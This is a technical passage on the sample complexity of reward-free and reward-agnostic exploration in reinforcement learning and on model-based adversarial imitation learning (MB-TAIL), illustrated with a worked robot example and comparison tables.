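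Jin and colleagues and the papers on RF-UCRL and RF-Express let the transitions change from one step to the next, while Zhang, Du and Ji (2021) keep them the same. For a single reward, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives H³SA/ε² as the best achievable rate, up to logarithms, when transitions may change. When they stay the same, the rate is H²SA/ε², which Jin and colleagues credit to Dann and Brunskill (2015). The table shows the leading terms, and its last column omits constants and logarithms.

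| Task | Result | May transitions change with the step? | Episodes | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward | Jin and colleagues | Yes | $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 640 million |
| Every reward | RF-UCRL | Yes | $H^4SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | 64 million |
| Every reward | RF-Express | Yes | $H^3SA(S+\log\frac1\delta)/\epsilon^2$ | 6.4 million |
| Every reward | Zhang, Du and Ji | No | $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 640,000 |
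| One reward | Best rate | Yes | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | 320,000 |
| One reward | Best rate | No | $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ | 32,000 |

Later work, from Jin and colleagues' algorithm to RF-Express, removed factors of H from the bound but not the factor of S². Exploring for every reward still takes S times as much exploration as exploring for one, whether or not the transitions can change from step to step.

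A trick that Jin and colleagues use to convert between fixed and changing transitions hints at the reason. They treat each combination of state and step as a separate state, so an environment with changing transitions becomes one with SH states and fixed transitions. For one reward, replacing S with SH in the rate H²SA/ε² gives the correct rate, H³SA/ε². For all rewards, the rate has two factors of S, but only one should become SH, because a move still leads to at most S different states at the next step. This gives H² × SH × S × A/ε², which is the rate of RF-Express. The two factors of S therefore count the states the learner moves from and the states where it may end up.

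### One average or a whole distribution

Suppose one of the robot's moves sends it to each of the 20 cells with equal probability, and the robot has tried this move 500 times. On average, it would land in each cell 25 times, but by chance the actual counts will differ from this by about 5.

Someone might choose a reward before collecting the data, such as 1 on the ten even-numbered cells and 0 on the others. The move is then worth 0.5. Some even cells appear in the data more often than expected and others less often, but these errors largely cancel, so the estimated value is off by only about 0.018 on average.

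Someone who sees the counts first can put a reward of 1 on only the cells that came up more than 25 times. There will be about ten of them, so the move is still worth about 0.5. But every cell with a reward now has a surplus, so the errors no longer cancel, and the estimate is about 0.578, which is 0.078 too high. This could easily lead to a bad plan. If another move reliably earns 0.55, the learner will prefer the first one and lose 0.05 each time.

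The error is more than four times as large as for the reward chosen in advance. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so the robot would need about 19 times as many observations to reduce this error to 0.018.

The same calculation works in general. With m observations of a move that has S equally likely outcomes, the estimated probability of each outcome is off by about $\sqrt{1/(Sm)}$. For a reward chosen in advance, errors of opposite sign offset each other, and the error in the average is of the order of $1/\sqrt m$, however many outcomes there are. A reward chosen afterwards can collect all the errors of one sign:

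$$\max_{\nu\in[0,1]^S}\;\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p(s')-p(s')\big)\,\nu(s')\;=\;\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|\hat p(s')-p(s')\big|\;\approx\; S\sqrt{\frac{1}{Sm}}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{S}{m}} .$$

To bring the error down to ε for a reward chosen in advance, the learner needs about 1/ε² observations of the move, because it only has to estimate one average. A reward chosen afterwards requires about S/ε² observations, because the learner has to learn the whole distribution.

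### Why no cleverer method avoids the factor

This calculation applies to a learner that uses the observed frequencies of outcomes as its probability estimates. Jin and colleagues show that every method needs that much data in the worst case, by constructing an environment in which no method can plan well for all rewards with less.

The construction starts with a single state from which each action leads at random to one of 2n end states, where the learner stays. Under every action, the end states are nearly equally likely, each with a probability within a fraction ε of 1/(2n). The learner knows this but does not know which end states each action makes slightly more likely. The reward depends only on the end state, so it can make any of these small differences matter.

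Jin and colleagues use information theory because, they say, they could not prove directly that a learner with good plans for every reward must have an accurate estimate of the distribution. For each action, they draw up a list of candidate distributions that differ noticeably from one another. The length of the list is exponential in n, so identifying the true candidate takes about n bits. They then show that the learner's plans for suitably chosen rewards are enough to identify it, so the learner's data must contain those n bits. All the candidates are so close to uniform that a single observation supplies only about ε² bits. The learner therefore needs about n/ε² observations per action, or SA/ε² in total.

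In most earlier lower bounds, the factor S appears because the learner has to study S different states. Here the learner studies only one state, and the factor comes from the number of states its actions may lead to.

The second factor of S comes from making n copies of this state. Jin and colleagues place them at the bottom of a binary tree, in which the learner can steer left or right without slipping. All copies lead to the same 2n end states, so the environment has fewer than 4n states. The robot's 20 states leave room for n = 4, which gives a tree whose four lowest states all lead to the same eight end states. If the reward includes 1 for visiting one particular copy, a good policy must go there and then choose well. Since any copy may be the rewarded one, the learner has to study them all, which takes S × SA/ε² episodes.

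Finally, the learner stays in its end state and collects that state's reward at every remaining step, of which there are about H. An error of ε/H in the value per step then costs ε over the episode. The learner needs H times the accuracy and thus H² times the data, so the lower bound becomes

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{H^2S^2A}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The theorem holds even if the learner only has to succeed half the time and transitions and rewards are the same at every step. It requires ε to be at most H/48, which is about 0.2 for the robot, so ε = 0.5 is outside its range and the theorem is only a guide there.

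The factor S might be larger than necessary when each action can lead to only a few states. Actions in the construction scatter the learner over about half of all states, whereas a slipping robot probably ends up in its target cell or one next to it. If a move has only five possible outcomes, the sum in the formula above has five terms, and the worst error is about $\sqrt{5/m}$ instead of $\sqrt{20/m}$. RF-Express would not benefit automatically, because the β in its bonus grows with S regardless of how many outcomes a move has. Someone who knows which cells are adjacent could use the smaller number in β.

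### The last factor of H

After 2020, a gap of one factor of H remained between this lower bound and the cost of RF-Express. The lower bound used transitions that never change, while RF-Express allows them to change. In 2024 Lazzati and colleagues closed the gap with a lower bound of

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\right),$$

which RF-Express matches up to logarithms. They obtained it from a construction that they had designed for judging candidate rewards in IRL.

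*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* proves a bound of H³S²A/ε² and is, to its authors' knowledge, the first to do so, but the result of Lazzati and colleagues is older and also includes the dependence on δ. The newer proof makes it easy to see where the extra H comes from. It modifies the tree of Jin and colleagues by letting the learner wait at the top for as long as it likes and by making the hidden probabilities at the bottom different at every step. The reward makes it best to wait until a particular step, which can be any step in the first quarter of the episode, and then go straight to a particular copy. A policy that leaves at any other time loses at least 1.

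The learner passes the bottom of the tree only once per episode. If it leaves the top at step 2, it learns only about the probabilities for a departure at step 2. It therefore faces H/4 separate versions of the original problem, each requiring H²S²A/ε² episodes.

### A list of rewards fixed in advance

Jin and colleagues left open whether the factor S is still necessary when someone has fixed a small number of rewards beforehand, without telling the learner. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that it is not, because for small enough ε, a learner can prepare for a list of rewards with almost as few samples as it needs for one.

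Their learner looks for a mixture of policies that covers the environment as evenly as possible. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ now be the mixture's occupancy measure. The learner picks the mixture that maximizes the sum of $\log\mu_h(s,a)$ over all states, actions and steps. (A small constant inside the logarithm takes care of states that it cannot reach.) Because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, neglecting any reachable place is expensive. At the maximum, shifting a little weight towards another policy π cannot increase the sum, so the derivative in that direction is at most zero:

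$$\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)-\mu_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le 0,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le SAH .$$

Jin and colleagues had a limit of 2SAH on each of these ratios separately, whereas this is a limit on their sum. After K episodes from the mixture, the learner has tried each move about $K\mu_h(s,a)$ times. The argument about variances behind RF-Express then bounds the error of a plan by about

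$$H\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{K\mu_h(s,a)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{H^3SA}{K}},$$

where π* is the best policy for the reward in question. Setting this equal to ε gives K = H³SA/ε², the same as the single-reward rate.

No factor S appears here because the learner estimates only one average per move. It plans backwards from the last step, so when it evaluates a move at step h, it has already calculated the values of the next states from the data for later steps. A subsampling procedure makes those data independent of the counts at step h, so the values can be treated like a reward chosen before those counts were collected. The learner also plans pessimistically, subtracting a penalty from moves it has rarely tried, so only errors along the path of π* affect the bound. The reward determines that path before any data exist.

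Going from one reward to a list of N requires only a small adjustment. The number of episodes needed for one reward grows with log(1/δ). If the learner allows a failure probability of δ/N for each reward, the probability that it fails on any of them is at most N × δ/N = δ. The logarithm then becomes

$$\log\frac{N}{\delta}=\log N+\log\frac1\delta .$$

With δ = 0.05, log(N/δ) rises from 3.0 for one reward (N = 1) to 7.6 for 100, so the learner needs about two and a half times as many episodes. An earlier method by Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) had the same dependence on N but needed H⁵SA log N/ε² episodes, which is higher by a factor of H².

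The learner can explore without seeing the list of rewards. Li and colleagues use the same exploration method for a fixed list and for all possible rewards. The only differences are that, for all possible rewards, the final number of episodes is S times larger and the planning penalties are larger.

### Why the list cannot wait for the data

An IRL method usually has no list of rewards fixed in advance, because it chooses each candidate based on the last one. Even if it tries only 30 rewards, it cannot set N = 30, because the allowance of δ/N applies only to rewards that are independent of the data.

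In the example with the 500 observations, the person used only one reward, but chose it after seeing the counts, by rewarding the cells with a surplus. To be sure of including that reward, a list drawn up in advance would have to contain every way of dividing the 20 cells into rewarded and unrewarded ones. There are 2²⁰ of these, about a million, and the natural logarithm of 2²⁰ is 20 × 0.69. For S cells the logarithm is S × 0.69, so the factor S appears again.

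Rewards can also take values between 0 and 1, which makes the list infinite. Li and colleagues deal with this by using a net, i.e. a finite set of points such that every possible case lies close to one of them. Their net does not consist of rewards. The error at one step depends on the reward only through the values of the next states, and these are just S numbers between 0 and H. A grid with spacing of about ε for each number has about $(H/\epsilon)^S$ points, and

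$$\log\left(\frac H\epsilon\right)^{S}=S\log\frac H\epsilon .$$

For the robot, the grid has 20²⁰ points, or about 10²⁶, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 60. If the learner's averages are accurate at every grid point, they are also accurate in between, because moving each of the S values by at most ε changes both the true and the estimated average by at most ε. A grid of reward functions would have raised the factor from S to HSA, because a reward function for the robot consists of 800 numbers.

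A net of rewards can still be the better choice when the rewards come from a small family. Suppose each candidate reward is a weighted sum of three known features, with weights between 0 and 1 and features that add up to at most 1. If each weight can take 200 evenly spaced values, the list contains 200³ = 8 million rewards, and its logarithm is 16, compared with 60 for the grid of values. Any reward in the family differs from the nearest one on the list by at most 0.0025 per step. Over ten steps, this changes the value of any policy by at most 0.025, so the best policy for the nearest listed reward is within 0.05 of the best for the true one. An IRL method can choose any reward in the family after seeing the data, because the list was fixed before the data were collected. With k features, the factor is about k instead of S, up to logarithms. The bounds that Lazzati and colleagues give for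 IRL do not use this smaller factor and include S whenever there are more than a few candidate rewards, even if the rewards are linear in known features.

However, the net only helps with planning. Li and colleagues guarantee a good policy for each listed reward, but their pessimistic estimates deliberately understate that policy's value, and an apprenticeship method also needs accurate values. Even under a single fixed reward, choosing a policy after seeing the data can cause the same problem as choosing a reward afterwards, because the values of the next states depend on what the policy does there. There are also far too many deterministic policies to list. The robot has 4²⁰⁰ of them, a number whose logarithm is 277, while the grid of values covers them with a logarithm of 60.

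### How small does ε have to be?

The rate of Li and colleagues applies only when ε is very small. Before the learner can choose its mixture of policies, it has to estimate which states each policy reaches, and their theorem implies that this takes about H⁷S⁴A⁴/ε episodes. For the robot at ε = 0.5, that is some 800 trillion episodes, compared with 320,000 for the main term. The main term grows faster as ε shrinks, but it exceeds the estimation term only when ε is below about 1/(H⁴S³A³), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the robot.

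*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* reduces the cost of preparation to H⁴S²A/ε. (It lists the earlier cost with H⁶ instead of H⁷, which makes no difference to the comparison.) Its learner never estimates what every policy would do. Instead, its online algorithm receives an artificial reward of

$$\frac{1}{c+n_h(s,a)}$$

for taking action a in state s at step h, where $n_h(s,a)$ again counts the earlier tries and c is a constant. The reward for any move declines as the learner repeats it, and the average of all the policies that the algorithm has used serves as the exploration policy. These rewards approximate the slope of the sum of logarithms that Li and colleagues maximize, so the result covers the environment about as well as theirs, up to logarithmic factors.

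The full cost for a fixed list is now

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon}.$$

The second term is HSε times the first, so the first is larger only when ε is below 1/(HS). For the robot, that threshold is 0.005, or a two-thousandth of the maximum total reward. At ε = 0.5, the second term is 100 times the first. The following table compares the amounts of exploration the robot needs, leaving out log N and the other logarithms.

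| ε | One reward | Fixed list (2026 method) | Every reward (RF-Express) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 320,000 | 32 million | 6.4 million |
| 0.05 | 32 million | 350 million | 640 million |
| 0.005 | 3.2 billion | 6.4 billion | 64 billion |

The table suggests a more modest conclusion than the paper's claim that its method makes reward-agnostic exploration "practical even in moderate-accuracy regimes", although the improvement over Li and colleagues is enormous. At ε = 0.5, the bound for a fixed list is five times higher than the bound for RF-Express, which covers every reward on any list. The fixed-list bound is lower only when ε is below roughly 1/H, which is 0.1 for the robot, and it approaches the bound for a single reward only at very high accuracy. The paper acknowledges that a gap to the best known lower bound remains at low accuracy. It also acknowledges that its version for all rewards,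 which has the same second term, is therefore weaker than RF-Express.

The new method also needs more computation. After each episode, it solves an optimization problem over the probabilities of every combination of step, state, action and next state. The paper estimates that a standard solver would take on the order of S⁶A³H³ operations, which is about four trillion per episode for the robot. However, the paper also points to a faster reformulation.

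### When one exploration pays for itself

Someone with N rewards to try can also explore separately for each, which takes N × H³SA/ε² episodes. Exploring once without a reward takes H³S²A/ε² episodes, so the two totals are equal when N = S. For the robot, this happens at about 20 rewards, where separate exploration takes 20 × 320,000 = 6.4 million episodes.

The logarithms that this comparison leaves out favour exploring once. RF-Express needs a number of episodes proportional to S + log(1/δ), so the confidence term is only added to S. Separate searches need a number proportional to N log(N/δ) to all succeed with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, both expressions come to about 23 when N = 5. If the unknown constants were the same, the robot would need about as many episodes either way at five rewards. But the comparison also assumes that each search starts from nothing, and a learner that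 reuses old episodes may need fewer, though this isn't guaranteed. The count of 20 is best read as an order of magnitude.

A classical IRL loop can easily exceed it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm takes roughly k/ε² rounds for k features, so with five features and ε = 0.5 it needs about 20 rounds, and discounting adds more.

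## How does apprenticeship learning use a model learned without rewards?

Adversarial imitation learning can try far more than 20 rewards. In the version that Xu and colleagues analyse, the learner tries about 32,000 inside the learned model, and each one depends on how the learner behaved under the earlier ones.

### Imitating the expert inside the model

Their framework has three stages:

1. Explore without a reward and learn a model of the transitions.
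2. Estimate the expert's occupancy measure from the demonstrations.
3. Search the model for a policy whose occupancy measure comes as close as possible to this estimate.

Four occupancy measures appear in what follows. The expert's true one is $d^E$, and the estimate of it is $\tilde d$. A policy π has the measure $d^\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat d^\pi$ in the model. The distance between two measures p and q is the L1 distance, i.e. the sum of all absolute differences:

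$$D(p,q)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\big|p_h(s,a)-q_h(s,a)\big| .$$

A small distance between two policies' occupancy measures is a good target because each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the policies' values differ by at most that distance, whatever the expert's reward is.

The search compares the estimate $\tilde d$, which comes from the real environment, with $\hat d^\pi$, which comes from the model. This is a problem because even the expert's own policy, run in the model, may not reproduce the expert's demonstrations.

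The robot with the kitchen and the workshop shows the size of the problem. In its model, the left door leads to the kitchen with probability 0.8 and staying there works with probability 0.9, while the true figures are 0.75 and 0.85. Suppose the expert takes the left door, stays if it is in the kitchen and leaves if it is in the workshop. Its policy then has these occupancy measures:

| Step | Room and move | In the environment | In the model |
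|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kitchen, stay | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Workshop, leave | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Kitchen | 0.825 | 0.87 |
| 3 | Workshop | 0.175 | 0.13 |

The distance is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.19. It also equals the difference in the policy's value between the model and the environment under a particular reward. Suppose the robot receives 1 in the rows where the model's probability is too high (the kitchen) and −1 where it is too low (the workshop). The policy's value is then 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.87 − 0.13 = 1.34 in the model and 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.825 − 0.175 = 1.15 in the environment, a difference of 0.19.

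This works for any policy, because weights of 1 and −1 turn each difference into its absolute value, and no other weights between −1 and 1 can give a larger sum. Mathematicians call it the dual form of the L1 distance:

$$D(\hat d^\pi,d^\pi)=\max_{-1\le w\le 1}\;\sum_{h,s,a}w_h(s,a)\big(\hat d^\pi_h-d^\pi_h\big)(s,a)=\max_{-1\le w\le 1}\big(\hat V^\pi(w)-V^\pi(w)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the largest error the model makes when it evaluates π under any reward w. If the model has the uniform policy evaluation property, this error is small for every policy, so the model also predicts every policy's occupancy measure accurately. The guarantee of RF-Express for rewards between 0 and 1 extends to rewards between −1 and 1 with at most twice the error.

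### How the errors combine

Xu and colleagues state the result as their Proposition 1. It assumes that

- the model's value for every policy under every reward is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}$ of the true value,
- the estimate of the expert's occupancy measure is within a distance $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{EST}}$ of the truth, and
- the policy $\bar\pi$ that the search returns is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ further from the estimate than the closest policy in the model.

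The imitation gap is then at most $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{EST}}+2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{OPT}}$.

The proof by Xu and colleagues goes back and forth between the two worlds. The gap compares the expert and the learner in the real environment. Replacing the learner's true value with its value in the model costs at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}$:

$$V^{\pi^E}-V^{\bar\pi}=\big(V^{\pi^E}-\hat V^{\bar\pi}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\bar\pi}-V^{\bar\pi}\big)\le D(d^E,\hat d^{\bar\pi})+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}} .$$

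The learner does not know $d^E$, only the estimate. A detour through the estimate cannot be shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), so

$$D(d^E,\hat d^{\bar\pi})\le D(d^E,\tilde d)+D(\tilde d,\hat d^{\bar\pi})\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{EST}}+D(\tilde d,\hat d^{\bar\pi}) .$$

It remains to show that the search can get close to the estimate at all. Here the expert's own policy helps. The learner does not know this policy, but it is one of the policies in the search, so the result of the search is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ further away from the estimate than the expert's policy is. Writing $\hat d^E$ for the expert's occupancy measure in the model,

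$$D(\tilde d,\hat d^{\bar\pi})\le D(\tilde d,\hat d^{E})+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{OPT}}\le D(\tilde d,d^E)+D(d^E,\hat d^E)+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{OPT}}\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{EST}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RFE}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{OPT}} .$$

The last step bounds $D(d^E,\hat d^E)$ by using the dual form again. Combining the three lines proves the proposition. If exploration fails with probability $\delta_{\mathrm{RFE}}$ and the estimate fails with probability $\delta_{\mathrm{EST}}$, the result holds with probability at least $1-\delta_{\mathrm{RFE}}-\delta_{\mathrm{EST}}$.

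The model's accuracy enters twice, once for the learner's policy and once for the expert's, which is unknown except through the demonstrations.

No step requires the expert to perform well, so the learner will imitate a poor expert as closely as a good one. The way the search works doesn't matter either, so researchers can replace the method used in one stage with a better one without changing the other stages.

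### Measuring the expert with the learner's own episodes

The obvious way to estimate the expert's occupancy measure is to count visits in the demonstrations. In the worst case, counting needs about H²S/ε² demonstrations to bring the distance below ε, which is 8,000 for the robot. Behavioural cloning needs only 4,000. A learner that explored millions of times and then just counted visits would therefore have a worse guarantee than one that copied the expert without exploring.

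A learner that imitates the expert well has in effect estimated the expert's behaviour. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) give a short argument for this in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. Suppose a learner falls short of the expert by at most ε under a reward r, and also under the opposite reward 1 − r. Falling short under 1 − r means exceeding the expert under r, so their values under r differ by at most ε. Anyone who knows the transitions can calculate the learner's value and use it to estimate the expert's. Since a good imitator can't avoid this estimation, it can use fewer demonstrations only by extracting more from each one.

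Counting is wasteful because it uses demonstrations both to learn what the expert does and to average out the effects of chance, such as slipping wheels. If the expert is deterministic, as Xu and colleagues assume, one visit to a cell at a given step shows what the expert does there. Most of the remaining demonstrations only average out the slips, which the learner could do itself by driving the same route many times.

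In 2020 Rajaraman and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called MIMIC-MD, for learners that know the transition probabilities and can calculate the effect of the slips. Xu and colleagues replace the calculation with episodes in the real environment:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Clone the expert on the first half. Where that half has no example for a state and step, the clone picks an action at random.
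3. Run the clone in the environment. For each step, count its visits only in episodes that have so far stayed within the states the first half covers. On these known paths the clone has acted exactly as the expert would.
4. For paths that leave the covered states, count the expert's visits in the second half of the demonstrations.
5. Add the two frequencies.

The demonstrations must be split because every demonstration in the first half stays within the states that half covers. A learner that used the same demonstrations in steps 2 and 4 would estimate that the expert never leaves those states.

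Suppose there are 100 demonstrations and the expert ends in cell 7 in 40% of its episodes, 38% by known paths and 2% by others. Counting in all 100 demonstrations gives a typical error of $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/100}$, or about 0.049. With the split, the learner estimates the 38% from 10,000 episodes of the clone, with an error of about 0.005. It estimates only the 2% from the 50 demonstrations in the second half, with an error of $\sqrt{0.02\times0.98/50}$, or about 0.020. The combined error is also about 0.020, less than half the error from counting in all 100 demonstrations.

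How much this saves depends on how often the expert leaves the known paths. If the expert visits a state at a given step with probability q, all m/2 demonstrations in the first half miss it with probability $(1-q)^{m/2}$, so it adds $q(1-q)^{m/2}$ to the chance of leaving the known paths. This amount is small for common states, because the demonstrations contain them, and for rare states, because the expert hardly goes there, and it is never more than about 0.74/m. Over S states and H steps, the probability p that an episode leaves the known paths is therefore at most of the order of SH/m. For the robot with 1,265 demonstrations, p is at most about 12%.

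The second half then has to estimate up to S small probabilities at each step, which add up to at most p. Each estimate is off by about the square root of the probability divided by m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these errors sum to at most $\sqrt{Sp/m}$, and over all H steps the total is

$$H\sqrt{\frac{S\,p}{m}}\;\lesssim\;H\sqrt{\frac{S}{m}\cdot\frac{SH}{m}}\;=\;\frac{H^{3/2}S}{m}.$$

Setting this equal to ε gives H^{3/2}S/ε demonstrations, about 1,265 for the robot. Plain counting corresponds to p = 1 in the same formula, which again gives H²S/ε². The clone still needs about H²S/ε² = 8,000 episodes to measure the known paths, but the robot collects these itself, and they are few compared with the millions it uses for exploring.

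*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) develops a closely related technique that repeats the expert's observed actions in a simulator with random outcomes and stops each run when it leaves the states that the demonstrations cover.

### A game between reward and policy

The last stage is the search for a policy whose occupancy measure in the model is close to the estimate. By the dual form, the distance is the largest margin by which any reward w can separate the two. This turns the search into the game of adversarial imitation learning, with one player for the reward and one for the policy. Xu and colleagues let the players take turns:

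1. Plan the best policy in the model for the current reward $w_t$.
2. Calculate this policy's occupancy measure $\hat d_t$ in the model.
3. Add $\eta\,(\tilde d-\hat d_t)$ to the reward, where η is a small step size, and cut off any values outside the range from −1 to 1.
4. After T rounds, average the occupancy measures and return the policy that corresponds to the average.

Step 3 raises the reward for moves that the expert makes more often than the learner and lowers it for the rest. With T = 32,000 rounds, the step size for the robot is about 0.018. If the expert makes a move in 60% of its episodes and the learner in 90%, the reward for that move falls by 0.018 × 0.3, or about 0.005. The rewards in this game serve only to bring the learner's behaviour closer to the expert's, not to estimate what the expert wants.

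The average in step 4 matters because the individual policies go to extremes. The planner makes a move whenever it can while that move earns slightly more than its alternatives, and avoids it completely once its reward has fallen far enough. Only the average of these policies settles near the 60%. To turn the average into a policy, the learner divides the average probability of being in a state and making a given move by the average probability of being in that state.

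How many rounds does this take? The update in step 3 is online gradient descent, a standard method for making a series of choices without knowing what comes next. Its guarantee concerns regret, which is the amount by which the choices made over all T rounds fall short of the best single choice in hindsight. Here Xu and colleagues show that the regret is at most $2H\sqrt{2SAT}$. Write $w\cdot d$ for the sum of all products $w_h(s,a)\,d_h(s,a)$, and $\bar d$ for the average occupancy measure. Then

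$$D(\tilde d,\bar d)=\max_w\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w\cdot(\tilde d-\hat d_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\cdot(\tilde d-\hat d_t)+2H\sqrt{\frac{2SA}{T}} .$$

In each round the planner chose the best policy for $w_t$. Replacing $\hat d_t$ with the occupancy measure of any other policy can therefore only increase the sum on the right. Let the replacement be the policy in the model that is closest to the estimate. No reward between −1 and 1 separates it from the estimate by more than its distance, so

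$$D(\tilde d,\bar d)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}D(\tilde d,\hat d^{\pi})+2H\sqrt{\frac{2SA}{T}} .$$

An approximate planner adds its own error. The last term falls to the order of ε after about H²SA/ε² rounds, which for the robot is 100 × 80/0.25 = 32,000. Each round requires solving one planning problem, which takes about 16,000 operations, so the whole game takes about 500 million operations. The constants in the proof would raise the number of rounds by a factor of 128, but one ordinary computer could still do the computation without running the robot.

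### What the method costs

Xu and colleagues call the complete algorithm MB-TAIL, for model-based transition-aware adversarial imitation learning. It uses RF-Express to explore, the split estimate to measure the expert, and the game to find the policy. Their theorem covers deterministic experts, episodes of at least five steps and any ε below 1, which includes the robot with its ε of 0.5. Without constants and logarithms, MB-TAIL needs

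$$\frac{H^{3/2}S}{\varepsilon}\ \text{demonstrations}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^3S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes of its own.}$$

For the robot, these come to about 1,265 demonstrations and 6.4 million episodes. The guarantee for MIMIC-MD requires just as many demonstrations, even though MIMIC-MD is given the transition probabilities. Xu and colleagues say theirs was the first method to need so few demonstrations in an unknown environment.

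*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists the same result as H^{1/2}S/ε demonstrations and HS²A/ε² episodes, because there the rewards of a whole episode add up to at most 1. An error of 0.5 out of 10 becomes 0.05 out of 1, so the robot needs the same number of demonstrations and episodes under both versions.

The proof allots an error of ε/16 each to the model and the estimate of the expert, and 3ε/4 to the game. This division is a poor choice in practice, because reducing the game's error takes only computing time. If the learner plays the game almost perfectly, the model and the estimate may each be off by ε/4. Allowing them four times as much error reduces the required exploration to a sixteenth and the required demonstrations to a quarter.

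Xu and colleagues describe the number of demonstrations as minimax optimal, which would mean that no method can manage with fewer in the worst case, up to constants and logarithms. This is correct for the dependence on H and ε but has not been established for S. They rely on a lower bound from the 2021 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues, which proves that with three or more states every learner needs at least on the order of H^{3/2}/ε demonstrations, even if it knows the transitions. This bound does not contain S, although Xu and colleagues print it with an S in the slides for their conference talk. The 2020 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues gives a separate lower bound of SH/ε, which contains S but a smaller power of H. For the robot, the two bounds are 63 and 400 demonstrations, while MB-TAIL uses 1,265. The remaining gap is therefore at most a factor of √H, or about three.

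MB-TAIL may also have room for improvement when the expert is known to be good, since it does not use that information. In the environment that Rajaraman and colleagues use to prove the H^{3/2} bound, the expert need not be optimal for the true reward. They show that if the expert is optimal, a learner can use this fact to reduce the gap in that environment from order H^{3/2}/N to order H/N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

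Exploring once takes the robot 6.4 million episodes. In the nested loop, it would explore afresh for each of the 32,000 rewards, at 320,000 episodes per reward, and need about 10 billion episodes, or 1,600 times as many. In general, this ratio is the number of rounds divided by S, or H²A/ε². If the game ended after 500 rounds, the ratio would still be 25.

The nested loop is a weak baseline, though. A learner can also update its reward and policy while it explores, as online apprenticeship learning does. The bound for that method is H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, or 64 million for the robot. MB-TAIL needs fewer exploration episodes than this by a factor of H, and it also needs fewer demonstrations. The lower bounds showing that 6.4 million episodes are necessary apply to learners that must be ready for every reward, so they do not show that a learner needs that many to imitate one expert.

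### A test at the edge of a cliff

Xu and colleagues tested MB-TAIL in Reset Cliff, an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and 20 steps per episode. In each of the 19 good states, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a random good state. Any other action sends the learner to a bad state, where it stays without reward until the episode ends.

The state probabilities make the task hard for a cloned policy. According to the supplement by Xu and colleagues, they depend on the number of demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, one good state comes up 82% of the time and each of the other 18 only 1%. At any given step, a particular rare state is therefore missing from all 100 demonstrations with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The cloned policy has to guess in a missing state, and four of its five options are wrong. As a result, it has about a 5% chance per step of going over the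 cliff and loses an average of about 8 of the 20 points the expert earns.

Xu and colleagues gave every method 100 demonstrations and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. They compared MB-TAIL with behavioural cloning, Abbeel and Ng's method, a related game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire, and online apprenticeship learning, the only one of the four that interacts with the environment. MB-TAIL used a fifth of its episodes to run the clone and the rest for RF-Express, then played 500 rounds of the game. From about 500 episodes up to 2,000, it had a smaller imitation gap than all four other methods, including online apprenticeship learning with the same number of episodes.

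The experiment is too far from the range of the theory to confirm Xu and colleagues' bounds, although they take it as confirmation. For this environment, H³S²A/ε² is 16 million divided by ε². Even with ε = 20, which would allow the learner to earn nothing, the formula gives 40,000 episodes, twenty times more than the experiment used. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that the method can work with far less data than the theorem requires. Checking the rates would require varying the number of states or steps and measuring how the required data grow.

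It is also unclear how RF-Express could explore usefully in so few episodes. With the constants in the published algorithm, its measure of uncertainty would stay at the maximum for every move until the learner had tried that move more than 20,000 times, so in 2,000 episodes it would have no basis for choosing between moves. Xu and colleagues report that they shrank the exploration bonus of online apprenticeship learning because the theoretical one was "too big and impractical", but they describe no such change to RF-Express. Presumably they also used a smaller bonus for RF-Express, or broke ties in favour of new moves.

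Finally, Reset Cliff suits any method that matches occupancy measures. In the earlier paper *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a class of environments with inescapable bad states that includes Reset Cliff. In these environments, a learner that takes a wrong action cannot return to the good states, so it cannot match the expert at any later step. Matching therefore pushes the learner towards the right action even in states absent from the demonstrations. In one such environment with 20 states and 1,000 steps, with known transitions and a single demonstration, the clone lost 998.87 of 1,000 points and the matching method lost 0.71.

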